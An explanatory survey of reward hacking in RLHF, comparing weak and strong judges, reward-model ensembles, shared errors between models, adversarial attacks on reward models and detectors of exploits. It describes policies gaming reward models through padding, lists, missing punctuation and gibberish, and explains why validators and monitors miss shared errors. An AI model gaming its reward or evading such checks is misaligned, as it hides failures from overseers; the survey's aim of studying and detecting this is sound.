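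*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* follows whole training runs, but with the roles reversed. A weak or a strong judge scored the policy's answers against a checklist during training, and a panel of three leading models checked the results. With GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge, the policy's performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak judge's score peaked at or near the end of training, so it did not reveal the decline. With the stronger judge, the policy was still improving when training ended.

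The same study found a warning sign that needs no validator. At intervals, the researchers had the policy write answers with the checklist in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers were under the policy without the checklist. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the checklist without seeing it. In all four training runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The method requires a written checklist for every prompt, so it can't replace a validator for ordinary human preferences. Where checklists are available, a small validator would be worth training only if it did better than this method.

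Gao and colleagues already had almost everything a proper test would need. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, optimised policies against all of them, and used a gold model to find where true quality peaked. The test would involve retraining the smaller models on separate comparisons, using them to score answers from the policy optimised against the largest model, and measuring how far the peak in each small model's average score is from the peak in the gold model's.

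## Whether small and large models make the same mistakes

Two reward models share more mistakes if they started from the same pretrained network, but many of the same exploits work even on models that were pretrained separately. A difference in size seems to reduce this overlap less than a difference in pretraining does. The evidence on size is indirect, because the best-controlled experiment compared reward models of equal size, and the broadest surveys tested language models on multiple-choice questions.

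### Twenty-five reward models of each size

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 language model fifteen times, five times each at 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five runs at each size differed only in their pretraining seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text the model learned from. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned every pretrained model into a reward model five times with different random seeds, producing 25 reward models of each size.

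For two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in conversation, the reward models learned from existing human comparisons. For the third, summarizing news articles, they learned from individually labelled examples to judge whether one text follows from another, so the score measured whether a summary was true to its article. The table gives the average accuracy on ordinary test data and the standard deviation across the 25 models.

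| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Helpful replies | Faithful news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

On these figures, the 25 models in each group are practically interchangeable, but they disagreed more about optimised answers. The researchers had one reward model pick the best of 64 summaries or 32 replies, then had other models of the same size score its picks. The first model's own scores showed a large improvement. The next table, calculated from the paper's average scores, shows how much of that improvement remained when other models did the scoring.

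| Parameters | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, separate pretraining | Replies, same pretraining | Replies, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 94% | 80% | 92% | 78% |
| 770 million | 92% | 74% | 90% | 79% |
| 3 billion | 89% | 76% | 89% | 81% |

For the 770-million-parameter models that judged summaries, about a quarter of the improvement was illusory when measured with separately pretrained models. A validator with the same pretraining as the picking model would have shown only 8% to be illusory, so the developer would have detected less than a third of the illusory improvement. The true share may be larger, because separately pretrained models can also make the same mistakes.

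The gap between the two kinds of validator persisted in larger models, although for replies it narrowed from 14 percentage points to 8. Larger models that shared their pretraining agreed less often than smaller ones. When picking the best of 64 summaries, two models with the same pretraining agreed 59% of the time at 220 million parameters and 43% at 3 billion. For separately pretrained models, the figures were 30% and 26%. Two models choosing at random would agree less than 2% of the time.

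These results measure independence between models of the same size, and none of the comparisons had a small model score a larger one's picks. They still matter for small validators, because a 220-million-parameter network can't start from the weights of a 3-billion-parameter one. Choosing a smaller validator therefore normally means separate pretraining, although some of that independence may be lost if its developer trained it to imitate the larger model. The researchers released all fifteen pretrained networks, so another team could fine-tune them, let a 3-billion-parameter model do the picking, and measure how much of the exaggeration the 220-million-parameter models detect.

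Reward models disagreed more as the policy was trained with reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers took five of the policy's summaries for each post and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. Separately pretrained models agreed least.

Separate pretraining also helped when several reward models picked summaries together. T5-XXL, a larger reward model, rated the summaries picked by a single 770-million-parameter model above the original policy's 79.2% of the time. Averaging five models of that size with the same pretraining raised this to 81.4%, and averaging five separately pretrained ones raised it to 85.0%, almost the same as a single 3-billion-parameter model (85.3%). Five of the smallest models reached only 72.1% even with separate pretraining, well below the single 770-million-parameter model.

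### Exploits that every model rewarded

Averaging reward models did not eliminate every exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against single 770-million-parameter reward models and against the average of five separately pretrained ones, and tracked simple features of the answers. With the average, Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied longer stretches of the original post, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

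In the reply task, the policies learned to write lists. By the end of training, about half of the answers were lists, both with the average of the reward models and with three of the five single models. Only about 8% of answers in the human comparisons were lists, and they were as common among the rejected answers as among the preferred ones, so it isn't clear why the reward models gave lists higher scores.

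The researchers' explanation is that reward models tend to disagree about borderline answers but not about answers far from their training data. Suppose five models have each learned that ten extra words add about 0.1 to a summary's score, which is roughly right for summaries of up to 50 words. All five will then add about 3 points for 300 words of padding, and their agreement will make the score look reliable. Exploits that extend a trend all the models have learned are therefore an exception to Millidge's expectation that scores on very strange answers would depend on chance factors such as the initial weights. That expectation is still plausible for an odd string of semicolons.

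A larger judge didn't solve the problem either. PaLM-2-Large, the second judge, hadn't seen the human comparisons and revealed more over-optimisation during reinforcement learning than T5-XXL, which was trained on them. The researchers concluded that a judge trained on the same comparisons as the optimised reward model can overstate quality. PaLM-2-Large also differed from T5-XXL in other ways, so the comparisons may not fully explain the gap. Within each task, all the smaller reward models were trained on the same human data, so the experiment can't show how many of the exploits a validator trained on separate comparisons would have caught.

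### Similar kinds of error

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one in its checklist training runs. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge since the previous check were rejected by all three members of the checking panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). They weighted each criterion by its importance in the checklist.

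With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. These results are for a policy with 7 billion parameters. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way, with the share on medical questions starting near 39% and rising by about 25 percentage points.

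The researchers then sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from all four main runs by type. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related point, or just the right general topic, in place of what the criterion asked for. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made the three types in nearly the same proportions. The researchers take this as a sign that the mistakes come from the difficulty of checklist marking rather than from weaknesses particular to one model.

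Two judges can have the same proportion of their mistakes in each category without being wrong about the same answers. Suppose two judges mark the same 10,000 criteria. The weak one wrongly credits 700 of them and the strong one 100, and each judge's mistakes are split evenly among three categories. All of the strong judge's 100 mistakes could be among the weak judge's 700, or none could be. If the mistakes were unrelated, about 7 would be. The proportions would be the same in every case, but the strong judge's value as a validator depends heavily on how many mistakes the two share.

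The two judges in the study graded different answers, because each was used to train a separate policy. A language model also sorted their mistakes into only three broad categories, which could each include many different kinds. Measuring the overlap would require giving the strong judge the answers on which the weak judge wrongly credited criteria, and counting how many of those criteria the strong judge also wrongly credits.

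The contrast between the judges doesn't test the effect of size either, because OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o-mini. But the researchers did compare several candidate judges with the panel's majority verdict, using answers the policy wrote before training. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-OSS-20B, which has about a sixth of the parameters, agreed on 90.4% in medicine and 90.8% in science. Qwen3-30B-A3B is larger than GPT-OSS-20B but agreed on only 61.9% in medicine and 67.5% in science. It wrongly credited 37% of all medical criteria, compared with 5% for GPT-OSS-20B.

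In this case, the choice of model mattered far more than its size. But a small model that agrees with the panel nearly as often as a large one may still make different mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B was wrong on 9.6% of the medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 7.9%, and those mistakes could overlap almost entirely or hardly at all.

The panel's members may also share errors with one another. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, although the three models come from different companies. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, each member and GPT-OSS-120B scored only about 80 out of 100 on an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. Experts also disagree with one another, so the panel's shared errors don't explain the whole shortfall.

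After the policy was trained with the strong judge on medical questions, the panel of three models preferred its answers to the original policy's on 85.8% of prompts when using the checklist. Without the checklist, the panel preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer and less accurate, and about 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded answers for including something. The models could recognise the worse answers, but the checklist favoured those answers, so a validator of any size or family that used it would have missed the decline.

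### Disagreement as a warning sign

If two reward models make different mistakes, a developer can look for answers on which their scores disagree. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving tested how well this works for reward models that share a pretrained network. They copied a small language model many times, gave each copy a new final layer and a different random half of the human comparisons, and trained the copies to judge summaries. The base models ranged from 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

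Human labels are too noisy to show exactly how wrong each prediction is, so Gleave and Irving first trained another model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then ranked summary pairs by how much the copies disagreed and by how wrong the copies' predictions were. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 with three copies and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variation in error. The copies often made the same mistakes, which Gleave and Irving attributed to the copies' shared starting point. They suggested that several distinct smaller pretrained models might be better for this purpose than one large one. They didn't test this idea, which is close to what Millidge proposed a year later. A recent comparison of such methods, *RewardUQ* (2026), also found that a model's size and starting point affect the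 results more than the choice of method does.

Disagreement between reward models predicts answer quality better on extreme answers than on ordinary ones. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to attack one reward model with the help of another. The policy's reward was highest when its answer scored above average on the target but very low on the second model. One test used two 8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in the order of their training data, and a 70-billion-parameter gold model to measure true quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary answers but −0.70 on the attacking policy's answers, where greater disagreement usually meant lower quality.

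A developer watching for disagreement would therefore learn little while the policy's answers were still ordinary. The −0.70 probably also overstates how useful disagreement would be in normal training, because the attacking policy was searching for it. When the researchers instead trained a policy against one reward model for three times the ideal number of steps, its answers were often still good, though they had quirks such as too much formatting.

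Bukharin and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a smaller reward model can expose a larger one's mistakes. They attacked a 340-billion-parameter reward model, using a 70-billion-parameter one as the second model. Human judges preferred the answer that the larger model had ranked lower in 79% of the pairs the attack produced, compared with 18% of pairs from an ordinary over-optimised policy. The larger model, unlike the smaller one, gave high scores to answers without punctuation.

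Even so, a model with 70 billion parameters is not a small validator. The researchers acknowledge that their method misses any bad answer that both models rate highly, so the 79% doesn't measure how many of the larger model's mistakes the smaller one would catch.

Another experiment tested whether answers that fooled one reward model would fool the others. Attacks on a 27-billion-parameter model worked weakly on other models, and attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model didn't work on the 340-billion one. Attacks on the 340-billion model didn't work on the 70-billion one either, but that was almost inevitable, because they had selected answers to which the smaller model gave low scores.

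One result suggests that models from the same family miss the same mistakes. The 70-billion-parameter reward model was based on Meta's Llama. Human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks on it and DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%, but a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, almost six times as many as the reward model, confirmed only 24%. On attacks against the two reward models not based on Llama, the same Llama judge confirmed 99% and 82%, close to the human figures of 100% and 79%. This is only one case, and the attacks on the Llama-based reward model put gibberish in the middle of long answers, where it may be easier to overlook.

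A developer who finds such mistakes can use them to repair the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the attacking answers to the reward model's training data as examples of bad answers. Policies could then train two to three times as long before their quality fell. After two rounds of this, the attacks stopped working.

### Small relatives and small strangers

Goel and colleagues directly compared small and large models on the same questions, though these were not reward models. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and others with 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks. The larger models, when trained on correct answers, got about 86.3% of the test questions right on average. Adding the questions that only the smaller model got right brings the total to 89.2%.

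The smaller models were therefore right on about a fifth of the questions that the larger ones got wrong (2.9 of 13.7 percentage points). If the mistakes had been unrelated, the smaller models would have been right on about four fifths of those questions, in line with their overall accuracy of about 79%. Part of the overlap in mistakes would occur however independent the models were, because some questions are hard for every model and some may have wrong answer keys.

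Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and an unusual network design didn't seem to be enough to avoid it.

Kim and colleagues calculated how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using 349 models that had answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. Two models picking wrong answers at random would agree 12.7% of the time. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the agreement rate from the two models' companies, architectures, sizes and accuracies, to measure how much each kind of similarity matters.

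The table uses their formula to compare possible validators for a main model whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average. A relative shares the main model's company and architecture, and a stranger shares neither. "Same size" means the size difference is one standard deviation below average, and "smaller" means it is one standard deviation above. The less accurate validators are one standard deviation below average in accuracy.

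| Validator | As accurate as the main model | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sized relative | 61% | 54% |
| Smaller relative | 57% | 50% |
| Same-sized stranger | 47% | 40% |
| Smaller stranger | 43% | 35% |

Choosing an unrelated model lowers the predicted agreement by 14 percentage points, while choosing a smaller model lowers it by only 4. Choosing a less accurate model lowers it by 7, but the loss of accuracy can outweigh the benefit of the extra independence. In the same paper, Kim and colleagues simulated companies that used language models to choose job applicants. The companies hired the best people when they used the latest models, which were more accurate, even though those models made more similar mistakes than models chosen at random.

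Even the 4 points may have little to do with size. Many of the 349 models are modified versions of the same few open models, so two models with the same number of parameters often come from the same pretrained network. The formula has no separate term for shared pretraining, so part of what looks like an effect of size is probably an effect of that. The formula also explains only 34% of the variation between pairs, so it can't reliably predict the result for any particular pair. On another leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A developer should measure how often two models make the same mistakes before treating them as independent.

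Models from different companies also tended to make the same errors on a task closer to what reward models do. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés suited job descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10 and compared some of the ratings with human ones. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65, well above the 0.4 at which the warning disappeared in the earlier illustration of shared error. Coming from the same company added only 0.02 to the correlation, which could be chance. The 0.65 is probably too high, because if a person rates a résumé too low by mistake, every model will seem to overrate it.

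This evidence suggests that a smaller model from a different company is the most likely to make mistakes independent of the larger reward model's, followed by a same-sized model from a different company and then a smaller model from the same company. It is fairly likely that both models from other companies are more independent than the smaller one from the same company. The multiple-choice results and the Llama judge's failure support this, although the résumé ratings showed almost no effect of company. The evidence is much weaker that a smaller model from another company is more independent than an equally accurate one of the same size. No study has compared all three on answers from a policy trained against a larger reward model.

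## What low cost buys, and how repeated use spends it

A validator with 0.7 billion parameters needs about a hundredth of the compute of one with 70 billion to score the same answer. The developer saves much less than that overall, because human comparisons cost the same whatever the size of the model trained on them, and because the policy usually costs more to run than the validator. Each decision based on the validator's scores also makes its later scores a little less trustworthy.

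### Scoring is cheap, labels are not

A network uses nearly every parameter once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. Scoring a prompt and answer that total 500 tokens therefore takes about 0.7 trillion operations with the small validator and 70 trillion with the large one. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as scoring.

Suppose a developer trains each validator on 10,000 human comparisons of 1,000 tokens each, using a processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second. The large validator needs about three hours of processor time and the small one less than two minutes. If a labeller spends two minutes on each comparison, labelling takes 333 hours for either validator, so the large validator's three hours of training add little.

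Keeping a validator's data separate also leaves less data for each model. If the developer divides the comparisons equally between the main reward model and five validators, each model gets a sixth of them. This lowers each model's agreement with people by 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points according to the Anthropic team's 2022 formula, depending on the base of the logarithm. The developer can avoid the loss by training every model on all the comparisons, but then any bias in the comparisons reaches all of the models.

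### What to spend the saving on

The simplest benefit of a small validator is that it can score more answers with the same compute. The size of this benefit depends on whether the answers have to be written specially for the validator. During reinforcement learning they don't, because the policy already writes thousands of answers. If the policy and the main reward model each have 70 billion parameters, writing an answer, scoring it and training on it take about 10 operations per parameter per token. Scoring every answer with a 70-billion-parameter validator adds 20% to this, and a 0.7-billion-parameter one adds 0.2%. But using the large validator on only one answer in a hundred also adds 0.2%, and that may be enough to track an average.

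Comparing saved versions of a policy is different because each version has to generate new answers. In the earlier example of two versions that differ in general appeal, the 0.6-billion-parameter validator needed 1,070 prompts and the 8-billion-parameter one needed 590. Even with more prompts, the small validator uses about a seventh of the compute for scoring. But if the policy has 70 billion parameters, the whole comparison takes about 1.6 times as much compute with the small validator as with the large one, because generating the extra answers takes far more compute than the small validator saves on scoring.

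A developer can also check more often. Checking every 50 steps instead of every 500 cuts the average wait for the next check from 250 steps to 25. This doesn't help if the validator's average peaks long after true quality does, and ten times as many checks give ten times as many chances for a random dip to cause a false alarm.

Using little compute probably matters most for vetoing, where a validator has to score every answer, and for pretraining. The processor in the example would need about 2,900 hours to pretrain a 0.7-billion-parameter network on a trillion tokens of text, and 290,000 hours for a 70-billion-parameter one. Few developers would pretrain a second large network just to check the first, but pretraining several small ones is feasible. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models differed most when they were pretrained separately.

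### Errors that averaging leaves

If k validators each have an error with variance t², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

t² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Adding validators shrinks only the second term. The first is what they all get wrong together, and it stays the same however many there are. Dividing t² by this variance gives the number of independent validators that would do equally well:

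effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority's label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. A hundred judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to 2.5.

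All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli calculated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel, by 6.5 points on one and 2.5 on the other. People disagreed about many of the pairs, which could make the judges look more alike than they are, but allowing for that explained only a small part of the shortfall. The effective number of independent judges was no higher, at 2.0, on a task closer to a validator's, picking the better of two chatbot answers.

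Unanimity was also weak evidence. When all nine judges gave the same label, they were still wrong on about one pair in eleven.

An earlier result looks more favourable to small judges. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three cheaper models (GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and the 35-billion-parameter Command R). The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The panel agreed with human annotators more than GPT-4 did on all three datasets, scoring 0.76 against 0.63, 0.91 against 0.84, and 0.87 against 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Its ranking of chatbots was also closer to the public's ranking on Chatbot Arena. At the prices of the time, running all three models cost a seventh to an eighth as much as running GPT-4 Turbo.

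Pooling explains little of this success on the factual questions. The best panel member scored 0.75, 0.90 and 0.87 alone, so nearly all of the panel's advantage came from GPT-4 judging that task poorly. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using its own knowledge when it only had to compare two texts, and telling it not to overthink raised its agreement on the first dataset from 0.63 to 0.73. Pooling helped more with the chatbot rankings, where the panel's correlation with the public ranking was 0.92, compared with 0.88 for its best member. It also reduced the judges' tendency to favour their own answers. None of the answers being judged came from a policy trained against a judge.

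### Weighting weak validators

A plain average gives good and bad validators equal weight. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a method that estimates each model's accuracy and weights its vote accordingly. In the experiments, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four tests of maths, science and general knowledge, and Weaver used 33 reward models and judges, none larger than 72 billion parameters, to pick one answer.

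| How the answer was picked | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| The first answer written | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| The most common answer | 72.2% |
| The top reward model on RewardBench | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect judge | 91.9% |

Weaver needs very few correct answers to set its weights, because it infers accuracy from how often the models agree. A simplified version shows how. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and three validators approve or reject each one, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% and independent errors. The first agrees with the second on 74% of answers and with the third on 66%, and the second and third agree on 62%. Write each agreement rate q as 2q − 1, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then, for the first validator,

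(2 × accuracy − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so its accuracy is 90%, and nobody had to label anything.

The calculation goes wrong if validators share errors. Suppose the second and third validators make some of the same mistakes and so agree on 70% of answers, with everything else unchanged. The same algebra then gives estimated accuracies of 81% for the first validator, 89% for the second and 76% for the third. This underestimates the best validator, the first, and overestimates the two that share mistakes. The problem matters a great deal for a developer whose small validators all come from one model family.

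Saad-Falcon's team found that the benefit of adding models tailed off, which they attributed to biases the models share on hard questions. Their large gain seems to conflict with Kohli's finding that weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with the correct labels available. Part of the reason may be that the accuracies of Weaver's models differed by up to 37.5 points, so ignoring the bad ones could help more, while Kohli's nine judges were about equally good. Saad-Falcon's team also explored grouping questions by how many of the answers were correct, a number a developer wouldn't know for new questions.

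They then trained a single network with about 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's combined score. On a hard science test, it kept 98.2% of the full system's performance. The paper reports a compute saving of 99.97%, but its totals for 100 answers, 35.35 and 1.01 quintillion operations, imply 97%. The most likely explanation is that the totals include the compute used to write the answers. Scoring with the small network added only 0.57% to that compute, which matches the ratio of parameter counts (0.4 billion to 70 billion).

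This is the best evidence that a very small model can judge nearly as well as a collection of much larger ones, at least on the kind of question it trained on, since the team trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. It doesn't show that the small model's judgments are independent of the larger models'. A network that learns to copy other models' scores will also copy their mistakes, so a developer who wants a validator shouldn't distil it from the reward model it is meant to check.

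### Five small reward models as a target

Coste and colleagues tested whether several small reward models could together resist over-optimisation. They trained five models with 44 million parameters each, starting from the same pretrained network and using the same 46,000 prompts. Only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data differed. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people, and in the main experiments the researchers flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate human disagreement. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

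They compared three ways of turning the five scores R₁ to R₅ into one reward. One was the plain average. The other two were more cautious:

worst case: R = the lowest of R₁, …, R₅

variance-penalised: R = average − λ × variance

The constant λ sets how heavily disagreement between the models counts against an answer. The five scores in the earlier example of Millidge's voting rules were 1.2, 0.9, 0.4, −0.3 and −2.5. Their average is −0.06 and the worst case is −2.5. Their variance is 1.75, so with λ = 0.5 the variance-penalised reward is −0.93. An answer that only one model overrates can still get a high average, but it can get a high worst-case score only if every model overrates it.

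Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Compared with the average result for a single model, the five models together raised the reference judge's final score by about 75% with noisy labels and about 30% without noise. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. The answers improved less than these percentages suggest, since the reference judge scored the ensemble's pick higher than a single model's on only about 58% of prompts.

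In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, and the policy then improved much less. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five models, measured by the variance of their scores, grew about two and a half times when the policy trained on the plain average, but only by about 20% when the reward penalised variance.

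Using several models helped at every size tested, from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, so the gains came on top of those from making the models larger. At 1.3 billion parameters, the variance-penalised rule beat single models on 74% of prompts in best-of-n, compared with 61% at 7 million. Four or five models were enough, and more would probably have added little.

However, policy training and best-of-n selection both used the combined score of all five models, and no model was held back as a validator. The results show that small models with the same pretraining and data still have different enough quirks for a cautious rule for combining scores to be useful. They don't show how well one of the five would have detected over-optimisation of a larger model. Eisenstein and colleagues also found exploits that every member of an ensemble rewarded.

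The model with the worst penalty on held-back comparisons was the one that didn't over-optimise, while some with better penalties did. This matters for choosing validators because, among models this similar, results on an ordinary test set didn't show which one was robust.

### Each verdict gives something away

Millidge warned that a policy could learn to pass its validators if the developer kept retrying. Statisticians have worked out how quickly this happens with ordinary held-back data. Suppose someone makes 100 sets of random guesses on 1,000 held-back comparisons and learns only whether each set got more than half right. They reverse every set that didn't, then take a majority vote across all 100. Those 100 yes-or-no answers are enough for the vote to match the held-back labels on about 60% of the comparisons. On new comparisons it will be right only 50% of the time, because it is still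 guessing.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses attacks of this kind on the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions. It proposes publishing a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeating the old score. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a related rule. When an analyst tests a result, the procedure returns the score from the training data unless the score on the held-back data differs by more than a threshold. In that case it returns the held-back score with random noise added. Analysts can then safely run an enormous number of tests on the held-back data, provided that few of them reveal a difference above the threshold.

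A developer could treat a validator the same way, checking only whether the average score it gives has clearly fallen and ignoring the exact number. But these results guarantee only that a score on held-back data predicts the score on fresh data, and a validator biased towards, say, bulleted lists will have the same bias on fresh prompts. If the developer keeps the versions that score best, later versions will gradually come to favour lists, and the theorems don't protect against that.

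### Selecting with a validator, or training on it

Alignment researchers disagree about whether rejecting policies with a validator is really different from training against it. The case for a difference is a matter of probability. Suppose 20% of a developer's training runs produce a good policy, and a validator passes 90% of good policies and 20% of bad ones. If the developer discards every policy that fails and starts afresh, 53% of those that pass will be good:

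(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.53

If the developer instead adds the validator's score to the reward, this calculation no longer applies. A slight adjustment may be enough to make a failing bad policy pass, and training is very good at finding such adjustments. Most bad policies would then learn to pass, and the share of good ones could stay near 20%.

The argument assumes that the runs are independent. In practice, developers look at what failed and choose the next recipe accordingly, which partly optimizes the recipes against the validator. Runs that train against the same reward model will also probably find the same exploits, and a validator that misses an exploit once will miss it every time. Some researchers conclude that the methods differ only in degree, and should be judged by how each changes the pass rates of both good and bad policies.

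That seems right, but the difference in degree can be very large. Training may make millions of small adjustments in response to scores, while a developer who rejects whole runs makes a handful of decisions. In the example, a run passes 34% of the time, so the developer needs about three attempts. These reveal very little about the validator, but the developer has to pay for three training runs, and a cheap validator doesn't lower that cost. Millidge's other suggestion, rewinding the policy to an earlier saved version, costs less but keeps whatever the policy had learned by then. Selection also works poorly if good policies are rare. With 2% good runs instead of 20%, only 8% of the policies that pass are good.

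### Retiring validators

Since small validators take little compute to run, a developer might use one for everyday decisions and replace it after a fixed number of uses. The developer could also leave one unused until the final check before release.

This works to the extent that the validators make different mistakes. If a second validator has the same error rates as the first but its errors are independent, 84% of the policies that pass both are good, up from 53%. If the second validator instead passes 80% of the bad policies that the first one missed, the share rises only to 56%, and a third validator of the same kind would add about as little. Retiring a validator removes the quirks that selection has exploited in it, but biases shared by all the available validators keep accumulating in the policy, and each new validator scores them favorably.

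The main expense is making the validators differ from one another. Pretraining a new small network costs far more than changing the random seed, and the new network still learns the biases in the human comparisons. Removing those biases requires new comparisons, from different labellers or about different kinds of answer. Unlike training costs, the cost of collecting these comparisons doesn't fall when the models are smaller.

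### Checks without a second reward model

Some signs of over-optimisation are available from models the developer already has. One is the warning sign from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that compares how probable the policy's answers are with and without the checklist in its prompt. The study calls this the self-internalisation gap and calculates it from ten answers to each of 300 prompts, written with the checklist:

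gap = average of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt and checklist)]

Both terms are averages per token. The gap is normally negative, so it peaks when it is closest to zero.

Within each of the four main training runs, the gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the reward from the panel of three leading models. Any two curves that rise together and then level off will correlate strongly, so it is better evidence that the gap and the reward peaked at close to the same time. The pattern also held for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. But the researchers ran each setting only once, so they couldn't measure how much the timing varies by chance.

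The method saves labels and calls to expensive judges more than it saves compute. Each check requires 3,000 new answers from the policy and a second pass over all of them. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, this takes about 20 times the compute that a 0.7-billion-parameter validator would need to score 3,000 existing answers.

Another approach looks inside the reward model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model called InfoRM, which squeezes each answer into a short list of numbers before scoring it. The training penalises any information in the list that doesn't help to predict people's choices. To look for exploits, the researchers record the lists for answers from the original policy and work out their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The distance of a new answer's list s from this cloud is

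D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance, D, measures how far an answer is from the average of the original lists, in standard deviations, and allows for features that normally go together. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, an answer that is high on one and low on the other is far from the average, even if each value is common by itself. If the original lists follow a bell curve in every direction, D² has a known distribution, so the researchers can flag answers whose distance is so large that it would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The share of flagged answers is the warning signal.

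In tests with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply as over-optimised answers appeared. GPT-4 had identified those answers by looking for known faults such as repetition, irrelevance and excessive caution, so the tests provide little evidence about subtler exploits. Distance from the cloud also measures only how unusual an answer is, so an unusually good answer could be as far away as an unusually bad one. However, Miao and colleagues found that normal answers from trained policies mostly stayed close to the cloud.

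The method doesn't transfer to ordinary reward models. In a standard model's internal representations, the outliers were more scattered and didn't reliably correspond to exploits. To use the method, a developer would have to build the main reward model for it from the start.

A detector trained on examples can extract more information from a standard reward model. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to find answers that a fixed reward model scores too highly, and a small network to recognise those answers from the reward model's last internal layer. The policy also earned reward for evading the detector, so both kept improving. The detector had only 25 to 50 million parameters and reuses computation the reward model has already done, so running it adds very little work.

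The researchers compared 500 good answers with 500 exploits that the reward model scored almost equally highly (0.91 and 0.89 on average). The detector gave the good answers an average of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34. Given one good answer and one exploit at random, the detector scored the good one higher 79% to 84% of the time, depending on the type of exploit. (The paper also reports error rates of 4% to 9%, which are too low to fit those figures unless they come from easier answers.)

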